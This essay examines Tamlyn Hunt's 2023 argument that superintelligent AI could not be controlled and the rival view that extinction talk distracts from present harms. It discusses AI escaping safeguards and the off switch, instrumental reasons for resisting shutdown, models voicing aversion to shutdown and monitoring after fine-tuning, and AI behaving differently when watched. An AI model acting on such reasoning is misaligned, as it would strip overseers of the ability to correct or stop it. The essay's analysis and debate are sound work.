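# Tamlyn Hunt's 2023 Scientific American article on AI danger and the dispute over "distraction"

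## The article, its setting in 2023 and its reception

In late May 2023, Scientific American published *Here’s Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, an opinion article by Tamlyn Hunt, who studies consciousness. Hunt argued that artificial intelligence would soon be able to improve itself and that people would then have no way to control it, whether or not it was conscious. He concluded that developers should stop building models more powerful than GPT-4, the strongest model that spring, and that the halt could be backed by force if necessary.

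Over the next three months, the magazine published two opinion pieces that argued instead that the fear of human extinction was misplaced and that readers should look at what AI was already doing to people. This disagreement is older than the articles and extends well beyond the magazine.

The alarm of 2023 concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language, such as GPT-4 from the American company OpenAI. Hunt expected LLMs to lead soon to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Because designing AI is a cognitive task, an AGI could design a better AI, which might design a better one still, with little or no human help. Participants in this debate call this process "self-improvement". The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and called the outcome an "intelligence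 explosion".

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this sense in a 2014 book that Hunt recommends. Hunt's definition is looser and requires only that the AI can surpass people "in a broad range of activities". The control problem, which Hunt also calls the "alignment problem", is how to keep an AI doing what people want when it is more capable than they are.

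An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or audio) and worse working conditions. The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms.

### Hunt's background

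According to his biographical note in the magazine, Hunt is a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who has written many papers on electromagnetic effects in consciousness. In a 2025 complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quoted in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he described himself as a longtime public policy lawyer, a law instructor and an AI safety advocate who had worked on AI policy for several years.

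This background does not include a career in building AI systems. Hunt's case in 2023 rests on general reasoning about what a far more intelligent agent could do, and on the findings and public remarks of people inside the field. He reports no experiments of his own. Readers should therefore judge his case as an argument rather than as expert testimony, though this is no reason to dismiss it.

He had already written for the magazine's website, whose blog network published his post "The Hippies Were Right: It's All About Vibrations, Man!" in December 2018. In that post, as Livni explained in *The science of “vibes” shows how everything is connected*, Hunt presented a theory of consciousness that he had developed with the psychologist Jonathan Schooler. The theory traces consciousness to resonance, which Hunt finds in nature at scales from the very small to the very large. It is slightly odd,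 then, that in the 2023 article a specialist in consciousness told readers that the debate about machine consciousness hardly matters for safety. Hunt thought it unlikely that the LLMs of the day were conscious, but he remained open to new facts.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made LLMs familiar to the public. GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on exams written for people, and some researchers were more worried by how quickly the models had improved than by how capable GPT-4 was.

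Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signers asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, according to Goudarzi (2023), who covered the letter for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. When Hunt wrote his article, he put the number of signers at almost 28,000, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Hunt had also signed the letter.

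Hunt's demand went further than the letter's. In this debate, a moratorium is a halt to training AI models more powerful than those that exist. The letter's signers wanted a six-month halt. Hunt described the letter as a call for a six-month pause "or a moratorium", and his closing paragraphs gave no date or condition for resuming training.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in April. He had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind LLMs, and the press often calls him the "godfather of AI". He resigned to speak freely about the dangers, according to *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit. He thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Hunt opens his article by quoting Hinton's admission that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "way off" but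 no longer did. Hunt also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a US Senate hearing in mid-May that regulation was "crucial".

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signers called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, were among them. Hunt's article came out within days of the statement. He cites nearly every other warning of the season but not this one, probably because he had already finished writing.

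These signatures are weaker support for Hunt's thesis than they appear. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement and was then surprised by the headlines. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he does not believe AI threatens human extinction. He had taken the statement to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger to take seriously without panic. The pause letter's demands were also much weaker than Hunt's, so a person could sign it while doubting that AI would soon escape human control.

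Other people thought the debate was focused on the wrong dangers. On 22 May, about a week before the extinction statement, contributors to the technology forum Slashdot were arguing over a news report on the subject. *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?* includes the report's quotation from four researchers who called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted attention on the companies building the systems, which in their view were concentrating power and deepening inequality. That spring, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, a more immediate concern than extinction.

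The split between the two groups of specialists predated ChatGPT. People in "AI ethics" mostly study present harms, while people in "AI safety" mostly study the control problem and other catastrophic risks. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just started working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

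### The sequence of articles

Hunt's article mentions the Senate hearing in mid-May and was online by 1 June, so it appeared between those dates. The first of the two opposing pieces, *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), followed on 12 July. Its author, Eisikovits, is a professor of philosophy who directs the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. He used "existential" in a different sense, to mean a threat to how people live and think rather than to their survival. Scientific American took the piece from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

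Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* on 12 August 2023. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who works on the social effects of language technology, and Hanna is a sociologist. They wanted regulators to rely on research into real harms and not on "glorified press releases about existential risks", in the words of the subtitle. The magazine reprinted the article in its February 2024 issue as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

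Between the online and print versions of Bender and Hanna's piece, Hunt published a second article in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. It refers to the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back, and the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted it on 9 January 2024, so the original appeared in the weeks between. Hunt had hardened his position and now held that the control problem has no solution, and that efforts to make AI safer only give companies an excuse to continue. He called for a worldwide pause on the most advanced models while people debate what to do.

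All four are opinion pieces. Scientific American labels two of them "Opinion", and Hunt's two carry a notice that their views are not necessarily the magazine's. It would be a mistake to cite any of them as the position of the magazine, which published both sides within a single summer.

The articles also do not reply to one another. Hunt's 2023 article does not discuss wrongful arrests, biased decisions or any other present harm, or whether fear of extinction distracts from them. Bender and Hanna do not name Hunt, and their complaint about press releases fits the extinction statement, with its famous signers, much better than it fits an essay by a philosopher. Hunt's second article does not answer either of the opposing pieces. The debate emerges from comparing the articles, whose positions on where attention should go cannot all be right. Some people, including Dan Hendrycks, the director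 of the Center for AI Safety, did argue that society can deal with both kinds of risk at once, but Hunt did not make this argument in 2023.

Hunt later wrote about more immediate harms in connection with a lawsuit against OpenAI. On 6 May 2025, acting as his own lawyer, he asked the federal court in Hawaii, where he lives, to bar the company from offering its products in the state until it had adopted a set of safety measures. He explained the suit that summer in a third article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American. It still discusses existential risk, but also covers the loss of professional jobs in Hawaii, political disinformation, and the misuse of Hawaiian language and cultural knowledge by AI systems whose makers had no permission to use them. Hunt was now asking for less than he had in 2023. He wanted a pause in one state, which would end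 once OpenAI kept promises it had already made, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing power to safety research.

The judge dismissed the complaint on 17 September 2025. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that affects the plaintiff personally. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii italicized the verbs in Hunt's allegations that jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The judge ruled that these were possible future harms that would affect everyone in Hawaii alike, and that Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI alone would also not remove the danger, since other companies could still offer comparable systems there. The judge allowed Hunt to amend four of his five claims. In October OpenAI was opposing his renewed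 request on much the same grounds, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

The judge ruled on who may sue and took no view on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Still, the ruling makes it harder to divide the two camps neatly. Even when Hunt turned to jobs and disinformation, he wrote about what might happen, while Bender and Hanna's case rests on harm already done to identifiable people.

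### Reception

The 2023 article drew little known response. Bioethics.com posted an excerpt, but no letter to the magazine, signed rebuttal or large number of scholarly citations has come to light. Nothing suggests that the article changed the public debate, in which Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement were far more prominent. It is useful as a short and unusually blunt statement of a view that many better-known people held in some form.

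By contrast, Hunt's earlier post on consciousness, published on 5 December 2018, drew a reply that named him on the same blog network six days later. In *Wait...Maybe the Hippies Weren't Right*, Tan (2018), a physicist at LaGuardia Community College in New York, judged the theory fascinating but not science. One likely reason for the difference is that hardly anyone else in 2018 was proposing that vibrations explain the mind, whereas a critic of AI alarm in May 2023 had many better-known targets.

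The fullest known response came from Kenneth Silber, who had fact-checked Hunt's draft. He published an essay about it, *The Specter of Conscious Machines* (2023), in Splice Today on 29 May. He does not name the magazine that had hired him, but he names Hunt and quotes sentences that appear in the published article. Silber was ambivalent about the existential threat. Chatbots had exceeded his expectations, and he accepted that some uses of AI were already troubling, but he wanted a fuller explanation of why machines would try to take over before he would worry about it.

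Silber objected specifically to Hunt's comparison of AI to a nuclear bomb, which can kill millions without being conscious. He thought the comparison was inadequate for an AI that supposedly outwits people, because a bomb does not outwit anyone. Hunt rewrote part of the passage to explain how an AI might cause a nuclear explosion. Silber would have liked more explanation of why consciousness is irrelevant, but he let the argument stand as opinion because his job was to catch factual errors.

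## Hunt's case that superintelligent AI could not be controlled

Hunt did not lay out his case in formal steps, but the first Scientific American article contains an argument with this structure:

1. LLMs are improving very fast. Hunt's main evidence is GPT-4's reported score on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for US lawyers. GPT-4 beat 90 percent of human test takers, a figure that later analysis lowered, while the previous model had beaten about 10 percent.
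2. At this pace, AGI will arrive soon.
3. AGI will improve itself without human help and become superintelligent. Hunt thought this might be a few years away or might already be happening.
4. A superintelligent AI will think of every safeguard before people do and get around it, including the off switch.
5. It will be able to act on the world by manipulating people, through computer networks and through robot bodies.
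6. People will probably have only one chance to get this right, so developers should stop now.

Hunt supports the forecast of self-improvement by comparing it to AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess in nine hours by playing itself millions of times. The comparison is loose because AlphaZero got better at chess, not at designing AI programs. It also learned from the clear result at the end of every game, and much of AI research has no equally clear score.

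Hunt thought AI might already be able to improve itself. This also causes a problem for his conclusion, because a halt to new training might then come too late. He does not say what people should do in that case.

### What the comparisons establish

Hunt relies mostly on comparisons to argue that safeguards would fail. He writes that nobody would expect a newborn baby to beat a grandmaster at chess, and that people should not expect to control superintelligent AI either. The comparison is sound in one respect. A spectator can be sure that the grandmaster will win without being able to predict a single move, so Hunt does not need to describe exactly how an AI would get past the off switch.

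However, one chess player can win only if the other loses, so the comparison assumes that people and AI would be opponents, which is part of what Hunt needs to prove. Developers also choose an AI's training data, what it is rewarded for and which equipment it can access, whereas the baby did not help make the grandmaster.

Hunt also compares safeguards to the tiny strands the Lilliputians used to try to restrain Gulliver. In Swift's novel the strands are too weak to hold him, but he breaks only some of them before a volley of arrows persuades him to lie still. Later he is tempted to seize forty or fifty Lilliputians and dash them to the ground, but he holds back, partly from fear of more arrows and partly because he considers himself bound by honor and hospitality. The story supports Hunt's view that weak restraints cannot hold a strong captive, but it also shows that the captive's motives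 matter a great deal.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville whose work Hunt cites, made the same point about unequal ability in a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said people have never found a way to make another person completely safe, since any employee might steal data, for example. But people are roughly equal in intelligence and power, so a group can control an individual. That protection would disappear, he argued, with a machine far more capable than everyone.

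Hunt's claims about speed are harder to defend. He writes that a superintelligent AI could design a new airplane or weapon system in about a second, but offers no calculation. Even if the design took a second, building and testing the airplane would take much longer. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* extends this objection. It argues that an AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to what it does, and that no amount of intelligence makes some of these systems predictable. This is a good reason to doubt that every plan of a superintelligent AI would work, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control, because people face the same limits and the AI would only need to cope with those limits better than they do.

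### The missing motive

The largest gap in the first article is that Hunt argues at length that a superintelligent AI could defeat people but hardly explains why it would try. He writes that it would manipulate humans "to do its will" without saying where this will comes from. Silber, the fact-checker, asked in Splice Today whether AIs would seek power and resources and, if so, why their lack of biological drives such as reproduction would not hinder them.

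The book by Bostrom that Hunt recommends does address this. One step in Bostrom's argument, as outlined in Quillette (2024), is that a superintelligence may have final goals that differ from humanity's. Hunt's article has no such step. He came closer in an essay he and Yampolskiy published in another science magazine on 2 August 2023. They wrote that an AI would resist being unplugged, either to accomplish the goals people had given it or because of goals it had developed on its own.

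The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom developed the standard answer, now called "instrumental convergence", in papers of 2008 and 2012. Some intermediate goals will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. A robot cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it does not fear death. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and information, and to preventing people from changing its goals.

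Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the idea mathematically. He assumes an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the option's possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Since nobody knows what a future AI will value, he assigns the values at random and favors no outcome in advance. An intermediate goal is convergent if most agents generated this way would have reason to pursue it.

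A simple case shows why staying switched on might qualify. Let *S* be the set of results an AI can bring about if it accepts shutdown, and *R* the set it can bring about if it keeps running. If *R* contains everything in *S* and more, then the best result in *R* is at least as good as the best in *S*, whatever the AI values, and for many sets of values it is better.

An AI that could control either a bank or a laboratory might prefer one or the other, depending on its goals. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all of an agent's options, so instrumental convergence often fails to predict what the agent will do. He finds the idea more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, as in the situation Hunt describes.

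In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the same way, an AI might find power useful without seeking it, or seek some power without disempowering humanity. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares so little about people that it would accept their ruin to gain power.

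Thorstad doubts that training will produce such an AI. He argues that the known cases in which systems learned the wrong goal mostly involve simple programs, while language models understand human values rather well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer to a direct question and still behave differently when it has a task to complete. But Thorstad is right that adding instrumental convergence does not complete Hunt's argument. Hunt would also have to show that developers will fail to give AI goals that outweigh the usefulness of power.

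### Does consciousness matter?

The full title of Hunt's article ends with "Whether It's Conscious or Not". Hunt argued that AI could kill millions without being conscious, as a nuclear bomb can. He was answering people who describe LLMs as mere automation and infer that they are less likely to break free from their programming.

If Silber is right that a bomb does not outwit anyone, the bomb analogy does not show that an AI could manipulate people without being conscious. Hunt rewrote the passage after Silber objected, adding that an AI might use nuclear bombs through people it had manipulated or, much less likely in his view, directly. The addition describes how an AI might kill people but gives no reason to think it could manipulate them without being conscious, so Silber's objection also applies to the published article.

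AlphaZero would have been a better example for Hunt, because it outplays the best human chess players and hardly anyone believes that it has experiences. People can also judge by results whether a system can plan or persuade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, argue similarly on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* They point out that a submarine crosses the sea without swimming as people do, and a robot arm works without blood. They expect that an AI could likewise predict and steer events without subjective experience, though they call this a guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also argues that a system could recognize when people were monitoring it and change its behavior accordingly, whether or not it felt anything.

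Silber also proposed a thought experiment about motive, in which a person is offered a promotion, a raise and dates with glamorous partners on condition that they spend the rest of their life in a dreamless coma. Most people would refuse, which suggests that what people want depends on being able to experience it. This is a good argument about human desires, but it does not show that a machine needs experience to pursue a goal, since a chess program pursues checkmate without enjoying it.

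VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, reached much the same conclusion as Hunt with a fuller argument. He treats intelligence and consciousness as separate properties and ties the danger to intelligence. If someone could make a current AI conscious without making it any more capable, he argues, the result would be a conscious AI of limited intelligence, which could hardly threaten humanity. He then describes two ways in which consciousness might still affect the risk:

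- It could lower the risk if conscious AI felt empathy and was therefore less inclined to harm people. VanRullen notes that human beings are conscious too and have created existential threats of their own.
- It could raise the risk if some advanced abilities turned out to require consciousness. Companies racing to build superintelligence would then have to make their systems conscious to succeed.

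Others expect consciousness to make AI more dangerous for a different reason. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote in Nautilus in 2023 that conscious systems would have interests of their own, which would make them harder to align with human values. Hoel (2026) argues in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that an AI that considers itself conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighs humanity's, while one with good reason to think it is not conscious would have no selfish motive to resist shutdown. He therefore proposes designing systems that could not plausibly count as conscious under any theory, though he accepts that they could still deceive people or escape control.

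*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on this question. It describes a study in which researchers further trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and an aversion to monitoring, although the training text mentioned neither. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The study concerns what models say about themselves and cannot show whether they are conscious. An AI does not need consciousness to be dangerous, but the study suggests that Hunt was too quick to set the subject aside, because an AI's beliefs about consciousness may influence how it behaves.

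### The second article and imperfect safeguards

Hunt later claimed, in his second Scientific American article, that the control problem has no solution. He relied on a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy, who argued that controlling an AI requires people to explain its decisions, predict its actions and verify both. Nobody can fully do this even for current systems. Hunt concluded that safeguards can only be probabilistic, meaning they will probably work but might not, and that a superintelligence would exploit "any tiny hole". Safety efforts would then only enable companies to keep building more powerful AI.

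Hunt had changed his mind about this. In the August 2023 essay, he and Yampolskiy had written that "Safer AI is better than unfettered AI", though they compared it to Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber. Hunt was also developing his own method to bias AI toward benevolence.

For the second article, Hunt put his argument to Jan Leike, who then led work on the control problem at OpenAI. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that a solution can be good enough or not, and that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI rapidly became superintelligent before strong solutions existed, Leike said, "You already know the answer to this question."

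Yampolskiy agreed that only probabilistic solutions are possible but thought they might be better than nothing. He estimated that research could raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent. Hunt thought an increase from 1 in a trillion to 2 in a trillion was more likely. Yampolskiy jokingly replied with the line "So you're telling me there's a chance" from the film *Dumb and Dumber*.

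Both men describe a doubling, but their estimates differ enormously. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, while raising it by one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of one life. Hunt's claim that safety research is useless depends on his figure, but he gives no calculation for it, and a chance of success can fall short of a perfect guarantee without being tiny.

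Hunt's best reason for pessimism is that a superintelligence would search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Even a safeguard that rarely fails offers little protection against an AI that can try every method. This reasoning applies to safeguards that hold back an AI that wants to escape. Much safety research instead aims to train AI that does not want to escape, and such an AI would have no reason to look for weaknesses. The lack of a motive to escape therefore weakens the second article as well.

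Safety research does net harm only if it makes people more likely to build superintelligence, and by enough to outweigh the protection it provides. Hunt's argument is therefore strongest if the research provides almost no protection. Suppose that companies have a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence. On Yampolskiy's figures, safety research cuts the chance that it then escapes control from 99 to 98 percent. If the research also raised the chance of building it to 51 percent, the overall risk would rise from 49.5 percent to almost 50 percent. But if research cut the danger from 20 to 10 percent, it would have to more than double the chance of building superintelligence to do net harm, which is impossible if that chance is already 50 percent.

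There is some support for the idea that safety research helps companies build more powerful AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. One example is training models on human feedback, which was key to the first AI assistants. But according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), although more capable models make fewer basic mistakes, making them resistant to sophisticated attacks requires separate research.

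Leike, who later moved to Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that imperfect methods had produced measurable gains. Anthropic uses one AI to tempt another into misbehaving and a third to judge the result. After fairly simple changes to training, one kind of serious misbehavior fell to essentially zero in its tests. Leike still considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, because researchers can read and understand what current models do but may be unable to follow a superhuman one. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, Hunt's conclusion is wrong even though safeguards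 will never be perfect.

Hunt also wrote in the second article that the more likely near-term risk was people using advanced AI for malicious purposes, rather than AI acting on its own, especially in great-power rivalry and in wars where AI takes over most of the strategy. Solving the control problem would not remove this danger, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a malicious owner.

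### The proposed moratorium

Hunt believed that governments could enforce a moratorium because training the most powerful models takes huge server farms and a lot of energy. He said authorities could shut the server farms down, "with force if required". He did not say who would use force or what would happen if the farms were in another country.

Pachocki's account supports the technical part of this claim, since he attributes progress in AI mainly to growing computing power. The political part has proved much harder. No general pause followed the 2023 letter or Hunt's articles, and by September 2026 OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra. In his interview that month, Yampolskiy said he thought at least two laboratories had suspended their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. He argued that competitors replace any company that stops alone, so the United States and China would have to make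 all the companies stop together. He now wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and sees safety measures as a way to buy time.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow it deliberately. Their statement counts against Hunt's assumption that enforcement would be as simple as closing server farms.

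The proposal closest to Hunt's idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders in March 2026. His Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would control AI through computing facilities, as Hunt had suggested, but leave existing ones running.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed it in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen.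 Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In his second article, Hunt had set a vaguer end point for a pause, a collective debate on AI safety.

The ban is broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever their other abilities.

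Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It had not become law by early December 2026. Casar had meanwhile named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

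## The case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In their Scientific American article, Bender and Hanna start with harms AI has already caused, including wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They are just as concerned about work. AI companies train their models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and contractors do repetitive and often traumatic labeling to keep chatbots from producing the most toxic material. Some employers lay people off, then rehire them at lower pay to correct the output of the software that replaced them. Neither this article nor the other opposing one in the magazine addresses Hunt's question of whether people could control a superintelligent AI.

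Researchers had documented some of these harms before ChatGPT existed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a 2018 study of unequal error rates in face-analysis software and a 2019 study of a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients.

More recently, European regulators opened investigations into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, over antisemitic content and sexualized material, including deepfake nudes, as Fortune (2026) reported. In October 2026, at least eight US states were suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states have not yet proved these claims, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children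 into ChatGPT.

Bender and Hanna also think warnings of extinction make matters worse. They regard the warnings as posturing that steers regulators toward imaginary dangers and away from the products on sale. As an example, they cite a White House meeting in the summer of 2023 where AI executives made voluntary commitments that they call "toothless".

The critics also attack the research behind the warnings, because much of it comes from companies, or from academic groups that receive a lot of industry money, and outsiders often cannot reproduce it. OpenAI says that GPT-4 can solve problems its training data did not contain, but nobody else can check, because the company will not release or even describe the data. Another example is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers reported finding intelligence in GPT-4's output. Hunt relies on this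 paper.

The case can be made even if extinction is possible. A regulator with a small staff has to decide what to study first. It can count wrongful arrests, interview the victims and find out whether a remedy works, but it can do none of this for a superintelligence that does not exist. Bender and Hanna call the danger a fantasy, which is a stronger claim than the case requires.

### Eisikovits on what people could lose

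Eisikovits agrees that policymakers need to address deepfakes, voice-cloning scams and biased decisions about loans and hiring, but he considers these problems familiar and "hardly cataclysmic". He also dismisses catastrophe scenarios as science fiction, including Bostrom's well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible destroys factories and causes car accidents to get raw materials. He argues that existing AI performs specific tasks, cannot make such multilayered plans and lacks independent access to enough critical infrastructure. This argument is about the AI of 2023 and no longer applies if later systems can plan this way.

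He also objects to ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. COVID-19 had killed almost seven million people, and the atomic bombs of 1945 probably killed more than 200,000. But past deaths are a poor measure of a new danger, since nuclear weapons had killed nobody before August 1945.

Eisikovits argues that fear of an AI apocalypse obscures a subtler harm, the loss of abilities and experiences that people consider part of being human. People who let algorithms decide whom to hire or what to watch get less practice at making such judgments and become worse at them. Recommendation systems replace chance discoveries with predictions of what a person will like. If ChatGPT ends writing assignments at universities, teachers will lose a key tool for teaching critical thinking.

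Eisikovits's argument is also mostly prediction. He offers no measurements of declining judgment, whereas Bender and Hanna rely on harm that has already happened. Still, the mechanism he describes is ordinary, since many skills fade without practice, and it requires no further advance in AI.

### Three claims in one

Critics of the extinction warnings often run together three claims:

- The risk of extinction from AI is negligible.
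- Talk of extinction distracts from present harms.
- AI companies benefit from the talk.

None of these claims implies the others. AI companies could profit from warnings that are true, just as a lock maker profits from warning about real burglars. And even if the risk of extinction is negligible, talking about it could make people more curious about every kind of harm from AI.

Shifting attention to extinction is a mistake only if extinction deserves it less than present harms do, so much of the dispute over distraction is about the size of the risk. If Hunt is right, some neglect of deepfakes might be justified, but even a small diversion is a waste if the risk is negligible.

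### Price on unlikely disasters

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thought that critics were dismissing extinction far too easily. He singled out a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal's editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the arguments for regulation. Price replied the next month in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and again in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024).

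Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, because the expected loss is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Price estimates that serious accidents happen on roughly one in 10 million commercial flights, and he suggests about the same odds as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

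He compares the dispute with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at a supplier warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died.

On this view, people need to be almost certain before they set AI risk aside, but they need much less certainty to justify investigating it. Price doubted that Nature's editors could be that certain when leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

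One objection to Price's argument is that it would let people block any project by imagining a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the estimated probability of an AI disaster is very far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on expert estimates, and Bender and Hanna distrust much of the research behind the alarm.

The principle also supports less than Hunt wanted. It is a reason to take a small risk of extinction seriously, but it does not establish that governments should halt development or show how regulators should divide their time. Price himself recommends addressing both kinds of risk together. He argues that good regulation has to deal with both and that specialists who work apart may use limited money inefficiently. Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise defended discussing present harms alongside doomsday risks in *AI Poses Doomsday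 Risks*, published two days before Bender and Hanna's article.

### The premises of the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and news reports. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation.
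3. Companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Politicians focus their proposals on future AI.

Another premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction. Technology executives were already powerful, and the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians also continued to act on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

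The claim that companies benefit from talk of extinction deserves more credit than this, but companies can also find it convenient to dismiss extinction. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, was skeptical of futuristic predictions and wanted attention on current problems. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on catastrophic risk and then endorsed one in Illinois in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Its earlier opposition fits the suspicion that companies prefer warnings to binding rules, but it also means that concern about catastrophe has produced proposals that companies did not want.

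Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's coauthors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. It does concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might tell companies to clean up their training data, while one worried about extinction might consider this ineffective.

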